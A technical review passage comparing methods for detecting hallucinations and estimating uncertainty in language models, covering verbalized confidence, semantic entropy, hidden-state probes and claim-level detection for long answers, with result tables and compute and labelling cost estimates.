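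Verbalized confidence doesn't require token probabilities, so it is an alternative to sampling when an API returns only text. Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the two in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, using four models, 500 questions from each of three open-ended datasets, and GPT-5.1 as the judge. All the models wrote a short chain of reasoning before the answer. The sampling methods used five samples at temperature 1.

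One prompt requested an answer and a single confidence number. Another had the model list several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1, including an option for "None of the above". For the sotorasib question, the model might write 0.6 for G12C, 0.3 for G12D and 0.1 for none of the above. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets:

| Detector | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | Mean |
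|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated number | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Stated probabilities for several answers | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| SelfCheckGPT, five samples | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

When the model states a single confidence number, the mean is close to Gabriel and Wang's 0.70. Having the model also list alternative answers raises the mean by 0.05, so one response does as well as semantic entropy computed from five. Wang and Zhang suggest that the list makes the model compare answers instead of rating one in isolation. The list adds a few dozen tokens, far fewer than four more chains of reasoning would.

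The methods tied on average, but the results differed between models. On the two Qwen models and DeepSeek, sampling did as well as the stated probabilities or slightly better. On GPT-5-mini, the stated probabilities scored 0.10 higher than semantic entropy and 0.07 higher than SelfCheckGPT. They beat both sampling methods on all three datasets, though the scores on one are imprecise because GPT-5-mini made only about 25 errors in 500 answers. The stated probabilities may have done better on GPT-5-mini because a stronger model repeats more of its mistakes, which leaves less disagreement for sampling to detect. But only one model showed this pattern, so it could just as well be a quirk of GPT-5-mini.

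A model's stated confidence can rank answers fairly well even when it is far too high. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Qwen3-4B was right 26% of the time. When it stated a single number, the calibration error was 0.64, so its stated confidence must have averaged around 90%, but the AUROC for ranking its answers was still 0.73. Listing alternatives cut the calibration error to 0.20. An operator who shows the number to users, or sets an alarm at a round figure such as 50%, should first check it against labelled answers.

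Verbalized confidence can also make samples more useful. Wang and Zhang had the models state their confidence in each of five samples, grouped the answers by meaning and averaged the numbers within each group. For the three prompts that request numbers, the mean AUROC rose to between 0.81 and 0.83, higher than for any method that used only the disagreement among five samples. So an operator who already plans to draw five samples can improve detection by generating a few more tokens in each.

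## Training a probe on hidden states for short answers

Token probabilities and stated confidence need no training, but they use only the model's output. A probe uses the hidden states behind that output. It first has to learn from examples which patterns in these states go with wrong answers, so how well it works depends heavily on whether later questions resemble the examples.

### How to train a probe

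Most later work follows roughly the procedure that Kossen and colleagues used. They took questions from public datasets and had the model answer each one, always choosing the most probable token. The program saved the model's hidden state at a chosen layer and token. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, each saved state is a list of 4,096 numbers. Every state then gets a label, 1 for risky or 0 for safe, and logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the labels. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, give the standard formula for such a probe:

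p(risky) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the total z into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12.

A probe with many weights can memorise its training examples. In their main comparison, Kossen and colleagues joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers, giving 20,480 numbers per answer for Llama-2-7B, but had only 2,000 training examples. A linear classifier with more weights than examples can usually separate the training answers perfectly, even if the labels are random. Regularisation counters this by penalising large weights, but testing on questions left out of training is the only way to tell whether the probe has learned anything general.

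The best layer to probe varies between models and tasks. Researchers usually train one probe per layer, compare the probes on a set of validation questions, and test only the best one on new questions. Reusing the validation questions would inflate the final score.

### Labelling by correctness or by entropy

Training an accuracy probe requires a grade for every training answer. A semantic entropy probe can be trained without grades or reference answers, so an operator could use users' own questions, but it requires ten extra answers per training question.

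Logistic regression needs two classes, so Kossen and colleagues split the entropies into high and low at a threshold, γ. They choose the γ that minimizes the sum of squared differences between each question's entropy and the mean entropy of its group.

Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 1.6 and 1.8. A threshold between 0.4 and 1.6 gives group means of 0.2 and 1.7, and the squared distances from those means total 0.10. A threshold between 0.2 and 0.4 would put the third question in the high group and raise the total to 1.17. The first threshold gives the smallest total, so the program labels the first three questions low and the last two high. Kossen and colleagues also tried splitting the questions into equal halves, which worked slightly less well.

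### What Kossen and colleagues found

They compared the two probes on five models: Llama-2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ Open, SQuAD and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The entropy probes predicted whether entropy would be high or low with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset.

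Finding wrong answers is the more important test of the probes. The two kinds of probe did this about equally well when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. The average difference ranged from 2.0 AUROC points in favour of the accuracy probe to 2.8 in favour of the entropy probe, where a point is 0.01. This is a good result for the entropy probe, which was trained without correctness labels.

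On unfamiliar datasets, the entropy probe led for every model:

| Model | Answers | Lead of the entropy probe, in AUROC points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | a few words | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | a few words | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | a few words | 7.9 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | a few words | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | one sentence | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | one sentence | 2.2 | 0.4 |

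According to the paper's appendix, each probe behind these averages was trained on one dataset and tested on the other three. This is a severe test, and an accuracy probe trained on several datasets might lose less performance on new ones. Each average also covers only four datasets, so the standard errors are rough.

The entropy probes still did worse than semantic entropy and the other methods that used ten additional generations. We would expect this, because an entropy probe learns to imitate semantic entropy from a single hidden state, and its labels contain the noise of a ten-sample estimate. An operator computes the labels only once, so it might be worth drawing more samples per training question or using a better estimator, such as the Bayesian one that Ciosek and colleagues developed.

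### Reading the state before the answer

Kossen and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. These predicted semantic entropy only slightly less well than probes that read the end of the answer. In the earlier example of a 500-token prompt and a 20-token answer, such a probe could flag the question after about 8 milliseconds, while writing the answer takes another 96. The operator could use the time saved to search for evidence or pass the question to a stronger model. However, like semantic entropy itself, the score applies to the question and is the same whichever answer the model then writes.

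Kossen and colleagues also tested whether the entropy probe responds to the model's uncertainty or only recognises types of question. They gave Llama-2-7B TriviaQA questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy also fell, from a cluster around 0.9. The probe had been trained without any such passages.

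This is decent evidence, since the questions were the same in both conditions. However, adding any long passage might also have shifted the hidden states and lowered the score. A test with an irrelevant passage would have distinguished the two explanations, because the model would have stayed uncertain and a good probe's score should have stayed high.

Probe results on BioASQ call for particular caution because the dataset has many yes-or-no questions. These usually produce low entropy, since they have few possible answers, and a probe can easily recognise them without measuring the model's uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues think this is why probes on even the early layers of Llama-2-7B did so well there.

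### Newer tests on unfamiliar questions

In 2023, CH-Wang and colleagues found that accuracy probes trained on one writing task did poorly on another. Later papers disagreed about how serious this problem is, partly because each defined "unfamiliar" differently. To settle the question, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They kept the test questions and the number of training examples (1,800) the same, and made the training data less and less similar to the test questions.

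The probe is a small neural network that reads the hidden states of a middle layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios, averaged over three sets of short-answer questions: TriviaQA, SciQ (school science) and CoQA. The ratio measures how well a method ranks answers by risk, based on the average quality of the answers that remain as the riskiest are removed first. A ratio of 1 means the best possible order and 0 means a random one, so the numbers aren't comparable with AUROC. A program called AlignScore graded the quality of each answer by how well it agreed with a reference.

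| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Probe: nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Probe: one other question-answering dataset | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Probe: three summarization datasets | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Probe: one summarization dataset | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| No training: sequence likelihood | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| No training: semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.53 |

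The probe beats semantic entropy on both models when it is tested on questions from the dataset it was trained on. With any other training data, it does worse than both semantic entropy and sequence likelihood. Training on the other question-answering dataset gave worse results than training on three sets of summaries, probably because that dataset consists of medical questions with long answers.

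Retraining a probe with a different random seed also changes its score. On SciQ alone, the standard deviation was 0.07 for the probe trained on nine other datasets and 0.10 for the one trained on summaries. When Stacey and colleagues averaged over three datasets, it was 0.03 and 0.05. The gap between 0.46 and 0.51 for Llama could therefore be chance, but most of the other gaps are too large for that. Llama's probe declined less with GPT-5 as the judge, from 0.68 on familiar questions to 0.55 when trained on the nine other datasets and 0.48 when trained on the three sets of summaries. The reference answers averaged only about two words, which suits sequence likelihood.

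A narrower change in the questions hurts a probe's performance less. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested linear probes on multiple-choice medical exam questions. The AUROC changed by about 0.03 when the medical specialty changed and by about 0.10 when the style of language changed. Moving to a different collection of questions hurt performance by varying amounts. On familiar collections, the probes beat entropy and self-consistency by 6 to 11 points but only matched P(True).

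A probe's score on familiar questions measures how well a classifier can recognise errors after training on graded answers from the same source. The score is useful to an operator who has such answers and whose users keep asking similar questions, but it is a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Semantic entropy has no weights to fit, so it can't overfit a task, although it works better on some tasks than on others. A paper that reports results only on familiar questions therefore compares a probe under its best conditions with a sampling method under ordinary ones.

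### Why entropy probes might transfer better

One reason the entropy probe may do better on new tasks, according to Kossen and colleagues, is that semantic entropy is a property of the model. The hidden states should therefore encode it more clearly than correctness, which depends on outside facts and imperfect grading. In support, they found that probes predicted high or low entropy better than they predicted correctness.

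Grading errors make that comparison less convincing, because they also lower an accuracy probe's measured score. Kossen and colleagues graded answers of a few words by word overlap, which makes many mistakes, and one-sentence answers with GPT-4. The entropy probe led by 7.7 to 10.5 points under word-overlap grading and by 2.2 to 6.2 points under GPT-4 grading. The larger lead under word overlap could be due to poor labels lowering the accuracy probes' scores, but it could also be due to the difference in answer length.

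Stacey and colleagues changed the training labels from AlignScore to GPT-5's judgments and tested with GPT-5 as the judge. On short answers from TriviaQA and SciQ, the probe's ratio rose from 0.74 to 0.86 on familiar questions, from 0.61 to 0.72 after training on nine other datasets, and from 0.51 to 0.55 after training on summaries. Part of this gain probably comes from using the same judge in training and testing. However, the relative losses from unfamiliar training data hardly changed. Training on the nine other datasets lowered the ratio by 18% with the old labels and 16% with the new ones, and training on summaries lowered it by 32% and 36%. Grading errors can explain some of the low scores, but they don't seem to explain the drop on new tasks.

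The other explanation, mentioned earlier, is that accuracy probes learn cues specific to the training dataset, such as which subjects the model is bad at. The newer evidence fits this better. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could still separate better answers from worse ones when trained and tested on the same dataset. So the information is still in the hidden states, but the pattern that reveals it differs between datasets.

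*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found something similar in Llama-3.3-70B. Linear probes scored above 0.95 AUROC on the kind of falsehood they were trained on. Some also worked on other kinds, but one trained on a special kind of lying fell to about 0.28, well below chance. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every kind. A general pattern therefore exists, but training on a narrow set doesn't ensure that a probe learns it rather than a pattern specific to that set. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also cites earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. This research includes supplied statements and deliberate lies, so its results may not carry over fully to a model's own mistakes.

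None of these newer experiments included an entropy probe, so they explain why accuracy probes fail but don't show that entropy probes avoid the problem. The BioASQ result suggests that entropy probes can learn local cues too. A direct test would train both kinds on the same broad mix of datasets, with careful grading for the accuracy probe. If the entropy probe's lead disappeared, the earlier lead was probably due to narrow training data.

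Until then, an operator can rely less on the probe for unusual questions. Stacey and colleagues built a detector that measures how far each hidden state lies from the training examples. For states close to those examples, it gives the probe and sequence likelihood equal weight. It shifts weight towards likelihood as the distance grows, and uses likelihood alone beyond the median distance. This needs almost no extra computation. For Llama, the detector scored 0.66 on familiar questions and 0.57 to 0.61 elsewhere, and was never worse than likelihood. For Gemma, it was slightly worse in one setting, scoring 0.61 against 0.64 for likelihood. They developed the method on SciQ, which is also one of the three test sets.

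### Prompt Embedding Probes

An ordinary probe uses the model's hidden states as they are. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) changes them by adding a few learned vectors to the model's input, where the vectors for ordinary words would go. These vectors are trained together with the probe's weights to make the hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly, while the model itself stays unchanged. With five vectors and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, training adjusts 24,577 numbers, compared with 4,097 for an ordinary probe.

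The tests used TriviaQA, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Each cell gives the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe, then that of PEP. For the unfamiliar test, both detectors were trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third.

| Questions | Familiar, Qwen3-8B | Familiar, Qwen3-32B | Unfamiliar, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762, 0.856 | 0.755, 0.868 | 0.549, 0.625 |
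| GSM8K | 0.776, 0.839 | 0.704, 0.783 | 0.568, 0.516 |
| MedQA | 0.700, 0.734 | 0.737, 0.838 | 0.512, 0.527 |

On familiar questions, PEP beat the ordinary probe in all six cases. With the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, it won two of three and tied the third. A version of PEP that read the hidden state before the answer still beat the ordinary probe, which read it afterwards, in eight of the nine cases. On unfamiliar questions, both detectors were close to guessing, except for PEP on TriviaQA. The three datasets differ greatly in subject and answer format, so transferring between them is harder than transferring between Kossen and colleagues' question sets.

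The gains on familiar questions may depend partly on a weak baseline. Mrykhin and Malykh tuned PEP's layer and the number and position of its vectors, but for the linear probe they tuned only the layer and kept a standard regularization setting. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) also tested probes on TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B. A small neural network that read ordinary hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.854, almost the same as PEP's 0.856. The prompts and grading differed, so the match could be a coincidence, but a direct comparison with such a probe is needed to show whether the learned vectors produce the whole gain.

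PEP also needs more compute than you might expect from how few numbers it trains. Training took about 85 minutes on one H200 GPU for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K. Mrykhin and Malykh didn't measure the compute needed to use the detector, but we can estimate it. Vectors at the start of the input change every hidden state after them, so to give users the unmodified model's answer, the model has to process the question and answer a second time with the vectors in place.

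For a 500-token prompt, a 20-token answer and an 8-billion-parameter model, that second reading takes about 8.4 trillion FLOPs. Sampling ten extra answers with a shared prompt and comparing their meanings takes about 6.4 trillion. PEP therefore uses more arithmetic than sampling here, but it is much faster because the model can read all the tokens at once. Placing the vectors only at the end might avoid most of the second reading, but that position was best in only one of the nine cases.

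PEP rereads the answer, so the model that reads it needn't be the one that wrote it. Mrykhin and Malykh found that detectors built on Qwen3-32B were usually the best at judging answers, whether Qwen3-32B or another model had written them. An operator who gets answers from a closed API could use such a detector, but would have to run a second model.

### Giving both methods the same tuning

Probe researchers use graded answers to make many choices, but they often copy their sampling settings from an earlier paper. Kossen and colleagues chose the layers for each kind of probe separately, by their AUROC on familiar data. For Llama-2-70B's one-sentence answers, they also removed training questions with intermediate entropy because this slightly helped the entropy probe. They computed semantic entropy from the usual ten samples at temperature 1.

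Li and colleagues' benchmark shows how much such choices can matter. It compares 16 detectors on the same answers, with 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so every probe faces familiar questions. These are average AUROCs over eight question-answering datasets:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-network probe | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.67 |
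| SelfCheckGPT, five samples | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.63 | 0.59 |

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy used the same five samples, so the gap of 0.11 on Llama comes from how each method scores them. Li and colleagues replaced the usual entailment model because it didn't run on their system. They also weighted each sample by the likelihood of the whole answer, which may have done more harm. Suppose two samples disagree and have log-likelihoods of −10 and −14. Counting them equally gives an entropy of 0.69. Weighting by likelihood gives the first sample 98% of the weight and lowers the entropy to 0.09, close to the score for full agreement.

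The benchmark also contains a detector called "Semantic Entropy Probe", but Li and colleagues trained it on correctness labels, which makes it an accuracy probe, by default on the last layer. Its results therefore can't show whether entropy labels help. They also used the test set to choose the direction of each detector's scores, which appears to turn any AUROC below 0.5 into one above it and makes detectors that are close to guessing look better than they are.

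Choices that look harmless on familiar questions can decide the result on new ones. Stacey and colleagues varied one setting at a time and averaged the prediction-rejection ratio over two models and three datasets, one of them with longer answers:

| Setting | Familiar questions | Probe trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Last layer, average over the answer | 0.52 | −0.05 |
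| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Linear probe, fitted in small steps | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Linear probe, exact fit without regularization | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Linear probe, exact fit with regularization | 0.44 | 0.11 |

The first and third settings scored almost the same on validation questions from the training dataset, although one was almost three times as good as the other on a new task. More training data didn't solve the problem either. With Llama, four times as many examples raised the ratio from 0.59 to 0.62 on familiar questions and from 0.30 to 0.32 on a different task.

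These results slightly strengthen Kossen and colleagues' finding. For Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, their accuracy probes read middle layers and their entropy probes read the last five, so the choice of layer should have favoured the accuracy probes on new tasks. But both kinds read only a single token, and averaging over the answer's tokens might have helped one kind more than the other.

For a fair comparison, the validation questions should come from a dataset used in neither training nor the final test. Researchers can use the graded questions to choose the probe's layer, token and regularization, as well as the temperature, number of samples and entailment model for semantic entropy. They should try a similar number of combinations for each method. Papers should report these settings, as *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) does for its probes' regularization, and state how many labelled answers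 each detector used. An operator with 2,000 graded answers could also use them to combine sampling with sequence likelihood, so sampling without labels may not be the strongest alternative to a probe that uses them.

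## Detecting false claims in long answers

A single risk score may be enough for an answer of a few words, but a long answer usually mixes true and false statements. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model-written biography of the linguist Alexander Vovin. The biography wrongly places him at the University of California, Davis, then correctly mentions a prize from the Japan Foundation. A reader can't tell from one score for the whole biography which statement to doubt. The detector has to score smaller pieces, which changes how much compute both sampling and probes need.

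### Splitting an answer into claims

Detection methods usually split a long answer into atomic claims, short sentences that each state one fact and make sense on their own. An auxiliary model does the splitting, replaces pronouns with names and drops irrelevant claims. In Han and colleagues' tests, biographies of at most 512 tokens yielded an average of 53 to 71 claims each, depending on the model that wrote them.

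The long-answer version of semantic entropy checks each claim separately, because two biographies of the same person rarely contain exactly the same facts, and comparing whole biographies would put nearly every sample in its own group. For each claim, the auxiliary model writes questions to which the claim would be the answer, the main model answers each question several times, and the detector averages the entropy over the questions. For 60 claims, with one question each and ten answers of 20 tokens per question, the main model writes 12,000 tokens, which is 23 times the length of the biography.

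Graph-based methods sample whole biographies. They split each one into claims, merge claims with the same meaning, and link every claim to the samples that contain it. The simplest score is the share of samples that contain the claim, which is the same as self-consistency. Another score, closeness centrality, is higher when fewer links separate a claim from the rest of the graph. These methods can mistake a true but minor detail for a false claim, because most samples may happen to include other details instead.

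Han and colleagues' probe needs the rewritten claims but no samples. The program feeds each claim to the model as a separate sentence and reads the hidden state at the last token, rather than using the hidden states from when the model wrote the biography. With Llama-3.1-8B, the last token gave a validation AUROC of 0.80, while the first gave only 0.55, because the model has processed hardly any of the claim at that point.

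### Probes and sampling on thirty biographies

Han and colleagues trained probes on answers to prompts from LongFact, a collection of questions on many subjects that call for detailed answers. They tested the probes on biographies of 30 people. Automatic fact-checkers labelled the claims, using web search for LongFact and Wikipedia for the biographies. The change of subject makes this test harder than most short-answer tests, which often take their training and test questions from the same dataset.

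| Model | Training claims | AUROC on biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,531 | 0.726 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,374 | 0.736 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4,204 | 0.745 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 4,469 | 0.758 |

Han and colleagues conclude that probes improve steadily with model size. But the improvement is small, and the amount of training data also increases with model size, so the table doesn't separate their effects. Each model also wrote its own biographies. About a third of the 3-billion-parameter model's claims were true, compared with 71% for the 70-billion-parameter model, so the probes were tested on different mistakes.

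The sampling methods used 2, 3, 5 and 10 samples. Across three of the Llama models and Gemma-2-9B, the probes did better than semantic entropy and P(True). They performed about as well as the best graph-based method and a hybrid that combines self-consistency and verbalized confidence. They also beat a detector labelled SelfCheckGPT. However, this version draws no samples and only prompts the model to assess each claim in context, so the result is weak evidence about the original method.

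The test set has 1,587 to 2,138 claims per model, but its effective size is smaller because claims from the same biography aren't independent. If a model confuses one person with another, dozens of claims go wrong together. Semantic entropy took so much compute that Han and colleagues scored it on a random 20% of the claims, or about 320 to 430 per model. Even if those claims were independent, the standard error of an AUROC around 0.65 would be about 0.03, so the test can detect a large gap between probes and semantic entropy but not a small one.

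### What the hundredfold saving includes

Han and colleagues plot AUROC against FLOPs, which few comparisons of detectors do. They report that the probe needs up to 100 times fewer FLOPs than the sampling methods, and that the difference is largest against closeness centrality with ten samples on the 405-billion-parameter model. They count one forward pass per claim for the probe, while the compute for the sampling methods grows in the worst case with the square of the number of samples.

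A rough recount suggests that little of this saving comes from writing fewer biographies. To probe 70 claims of 20 tokens each, the model has to read 1,400 tokens, which already takes more than twice as much computation as writing the 512-token biography. Writing ten extra biographies takes 5,120 tokens, less than four times the number read for the probe. The rest of the saving must come from not having to compare the samples, or from how the computation was counted.

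Comparing claims with other answers can easily take up most of the computation. If the auxiliary model checks each of the 70 claims against ten other biographies in separate calls, it processes about 370,000 tokens. If it processes each biography once and keeps the results in memory while it checks the claims, the total is only about 19,000. A better implementation of the graph-based method could therefore close much of the gap.

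The absolute figures are also puzzling. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the compute axis starts at around 10¹⁷ FLOPs per biography. The standard approximation of 2 FLOPs per parameter per token gives only about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for writing the biography and reading its claims. Reprocessing all the earlier text for every new token would bring the total to roughly 10¹⁷, but serving software avoids that work. The hundredfold figure is best taken as a sign that the probe uses much less compute, rather than as a measurement an operator could use to estimate compute needs.

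Every method in the comparison also relies on GPT-4o-mini to split the answer into claims, rewrite them and remove irrelevant ones. The operator pays for this even when using a probe. Writing out 70 claims takes about 1,400 tokens, nearly three times the length of the biography, though on a smaller model. This shared cost doesn't change the difference in cost between two methods, but it lowers the ratio. If a sampling method costs 100 times as much as the probe, and splitting costs five times as much as the probe, including splitting reduces the ratio from 100 to 17.5 (105 to 6). The ratio would fall less for graph-based methods, because they must split every sample.

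### Flagging names and dates as the model writes

Obeso and colleagues score tokens instead of splitting the answer. Their probes detect false entities, such as names, dates and citations, which have clear boundaries in the text. The probes can therefore flag a false name as soon as the model writes it. But they can miss false statements that contain only real entities, such as a claim that a real senator blocked a treaty that nobody opposed.

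An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it. The probe gradually shifts during training from matching the label on every token to matching it on the highest-scoring token of each entity. This suits errors such as "born in 2002" where only the last digits of the year are wrong.

Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version with adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the model's layers. The table compares both versions with semantic entropy. The training data did not include HealthBench, a set of medical questions, or MATH, a set of mathematical problems.

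| Test | Model | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

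Semantic entropy used ten samples in every test, but the kind of sample varied. On MATH, the model wrote ten complete solutions and the detector compared only the final answers. On LongFact and HealthBench, the program cut the answer off just before each entity and had the model continue it ten times, with each continuation at most twice the entity's length. GPT-4.1 then grouped the continuations by meaning.

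This adaptation probably explains part of semantic entropy's weakness on long answers, because the text before an entity often allows several true continuations. For example, "She later worked with" could lead to any of a scientist's real colleagues, so the samples would disagree even if the model knew all of them. In mathematics, where a problem normally has one right answer, disagreement is a much better sign of error, and semantic entropy matches the linear probe on the smaller model. The question-based version that Han and colleagues used would have avoided some of this ambiguity, but it would have taken more computation.

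Generating the continuations takes little computation. Half of the entities have five tokens or fewer, so ten continuations usually come to 100 tokens at most. An answer with 50 entities would need about 5,000 tokens, but GPT-4.1 may also have to compare up to 45 pairs of continuations for each entity, or 2,250 in all. Obeso and colleagues did not measure how much computation this takes.

The adapters also change what the model writes if they stay switched on during generation. With the default training settings, the altered 8-billion-parameter model won only 34% of comparisons with the original, as judged by GPT-4.1. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. Penalising changes to the model's token probabilities during training removed the damage and lowered the AUROC on LongFact only from 0.894 to 0.890. An operator who wants to leave the original model untouched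 could instead run the adapted copy over the finished answer, but this second pass takes extra computation.

Even the best probes catch only about 70% of false entities at a 10% false-positive rate, which Obeso and colleagues consider too low for deployment. If an answer contains 40 true entities and 10 false ones, such a probe wrongly flags about four true ones and misses about three false ones. The false-positive rate covers only the entities that annotators marked, but in live use the probe scores every token, so it could also wrongly flag ordinary words.

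In a trial on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the system stopped and declined to answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. With Llama-3.3-70B, this reduced wrong answers from about 55 to 10 per 100 questions, but it also reduced right answers from 21 to 10.

### The cost and quality of the labels

Training probes for long answers requires checking the facts in thousands of paragraphs. In Obeso and colleagues' study, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet found the entities, searched the web and labelled each one as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The last two labels counted as hallucinations. This cost about 70 cents per answer, or roughly $5,600 for the 8,000 long answers from one of the main models. Han and colleagues put the cost of their search-based labels at $6.60 per 1,000 claims, which comes to about $30 for their largest training set. The totals differ because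 the studies labelled different amounts of data and used checking models with different prices.

To check their labels, Obeso and colleagues had a person independently review 50 entities, and the person agreed with the label on 84%. They also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The annotation process caught 80.6% of these errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Natural errors may be harder to check than the planted ones, because evidence for the Wikipedia facts is easy to find.

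These figures are hard to reconcile with the probes' high scores. If 16% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would appear to score only 0.84 under the earlier formula for label errors, but the probe with adapters reached 0.905. With only 50 entities checked, the true error rate could be as low as 8%, which would raise the maximum score to 0.92. The errors may also follow a pattern that the probe has learned, since the same model labelled both the training and the test answers.

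As a partial check on this, Claude Opus 4, a stronger model from the same company, relabelled 224 test answers, and the probes' AUROCs rose by about 0.01. The probes had therefore not learned only Claude 4 Sonnet's quirks, although the two models could share many mistakes because they come from the same company.

The published labels have made follow-up work easier, but its results need careful reading. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report an AUROC of 0.953 for a small neural network on LongFact answers by Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.902 for a linear probe. For each probe, the reported AUROC and accuracy match to four decimals, which suggests a reporting error. Liang and Wang didn't test any sampling method.

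### Labels or hidden states?

The probes in these studies were trained on thousands of fact-checked examples, while the sampling methods used none. The probes' better performance could therefore come from the labels, the hidden states, or both. To find out, an experimenter would have to train detectors on the same labels but with different inputs.

In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split long answers by Llama-3-8B into claims and labelled the claims using Google searches. They then trained two detectors, a probe and the model itself, which they fine-tuned (trained further) to answer "True" or "False" about each claim. They compared these with SelfCheckGPT using 20 samples, and with the original model giving the same kind of verdict without fine-tuning. They measured balanced accuracy,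 which is the average of the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims caught, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Tested on LongFact | Tested on biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict without training | 69.9% | 72.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 samples | 69.1% | 71.9% |
| Probe trained on LongFact | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| Fine-tuned verdict, trained on LongFact | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The probe scored about five points higher than SelfCheckGPT on familiar material, but no higher on biographies. When Qin and colleagues trained the probe on biographies, it reached 77.0% on them, so it depends on training data similar to the test material, as probes for short answers do. The fine-tuned verdict scored higher than the probe in both columns. Having the untrained model reason before its verdict raised its LongFact score to 74.9%, slightly above the probe's, but required it to write out its reasoning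 for each claim. The study used 2,711 claims and kept only 10% for testing, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

Obeso and colleagues found almost the opposite about verdicts. When they asked their models whether a sentence from a long answer contained a hallucination, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68. Fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 labelled examples barely helped, while their probes did much better on the same sentences. The form of the training seems a more likely explanation for this gap than hidden states holding something the model can't express. The probe learned from a label on every token, while the fine-tuned model learned from one label per sentence. The model also computes its verdict from its last hidden state, so a fine-tuned verdict has access to much the same information as a probe.

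*Grounding Probes* allows an estimate of how much the labels contribute. Its task is easier to define, because the detector only has to decide whether an answer is supported by the source text supplied with it. With a 3-billion-parameter model as the separate observer, an untrained verdict had an AUROC of 0.661 and the probe reached 0.879. LettuceDetect, a much smaller model trained on the same human annotations to mark unsupported text, reached 0.864. It therefore achieved about nine tenths of the probe's improvement over the untrained verdict, without access to the observer's hidden states. The estimate is crude, because LettuceDetect is a different model and the researchers tried only one prompt for the untrained verdict.

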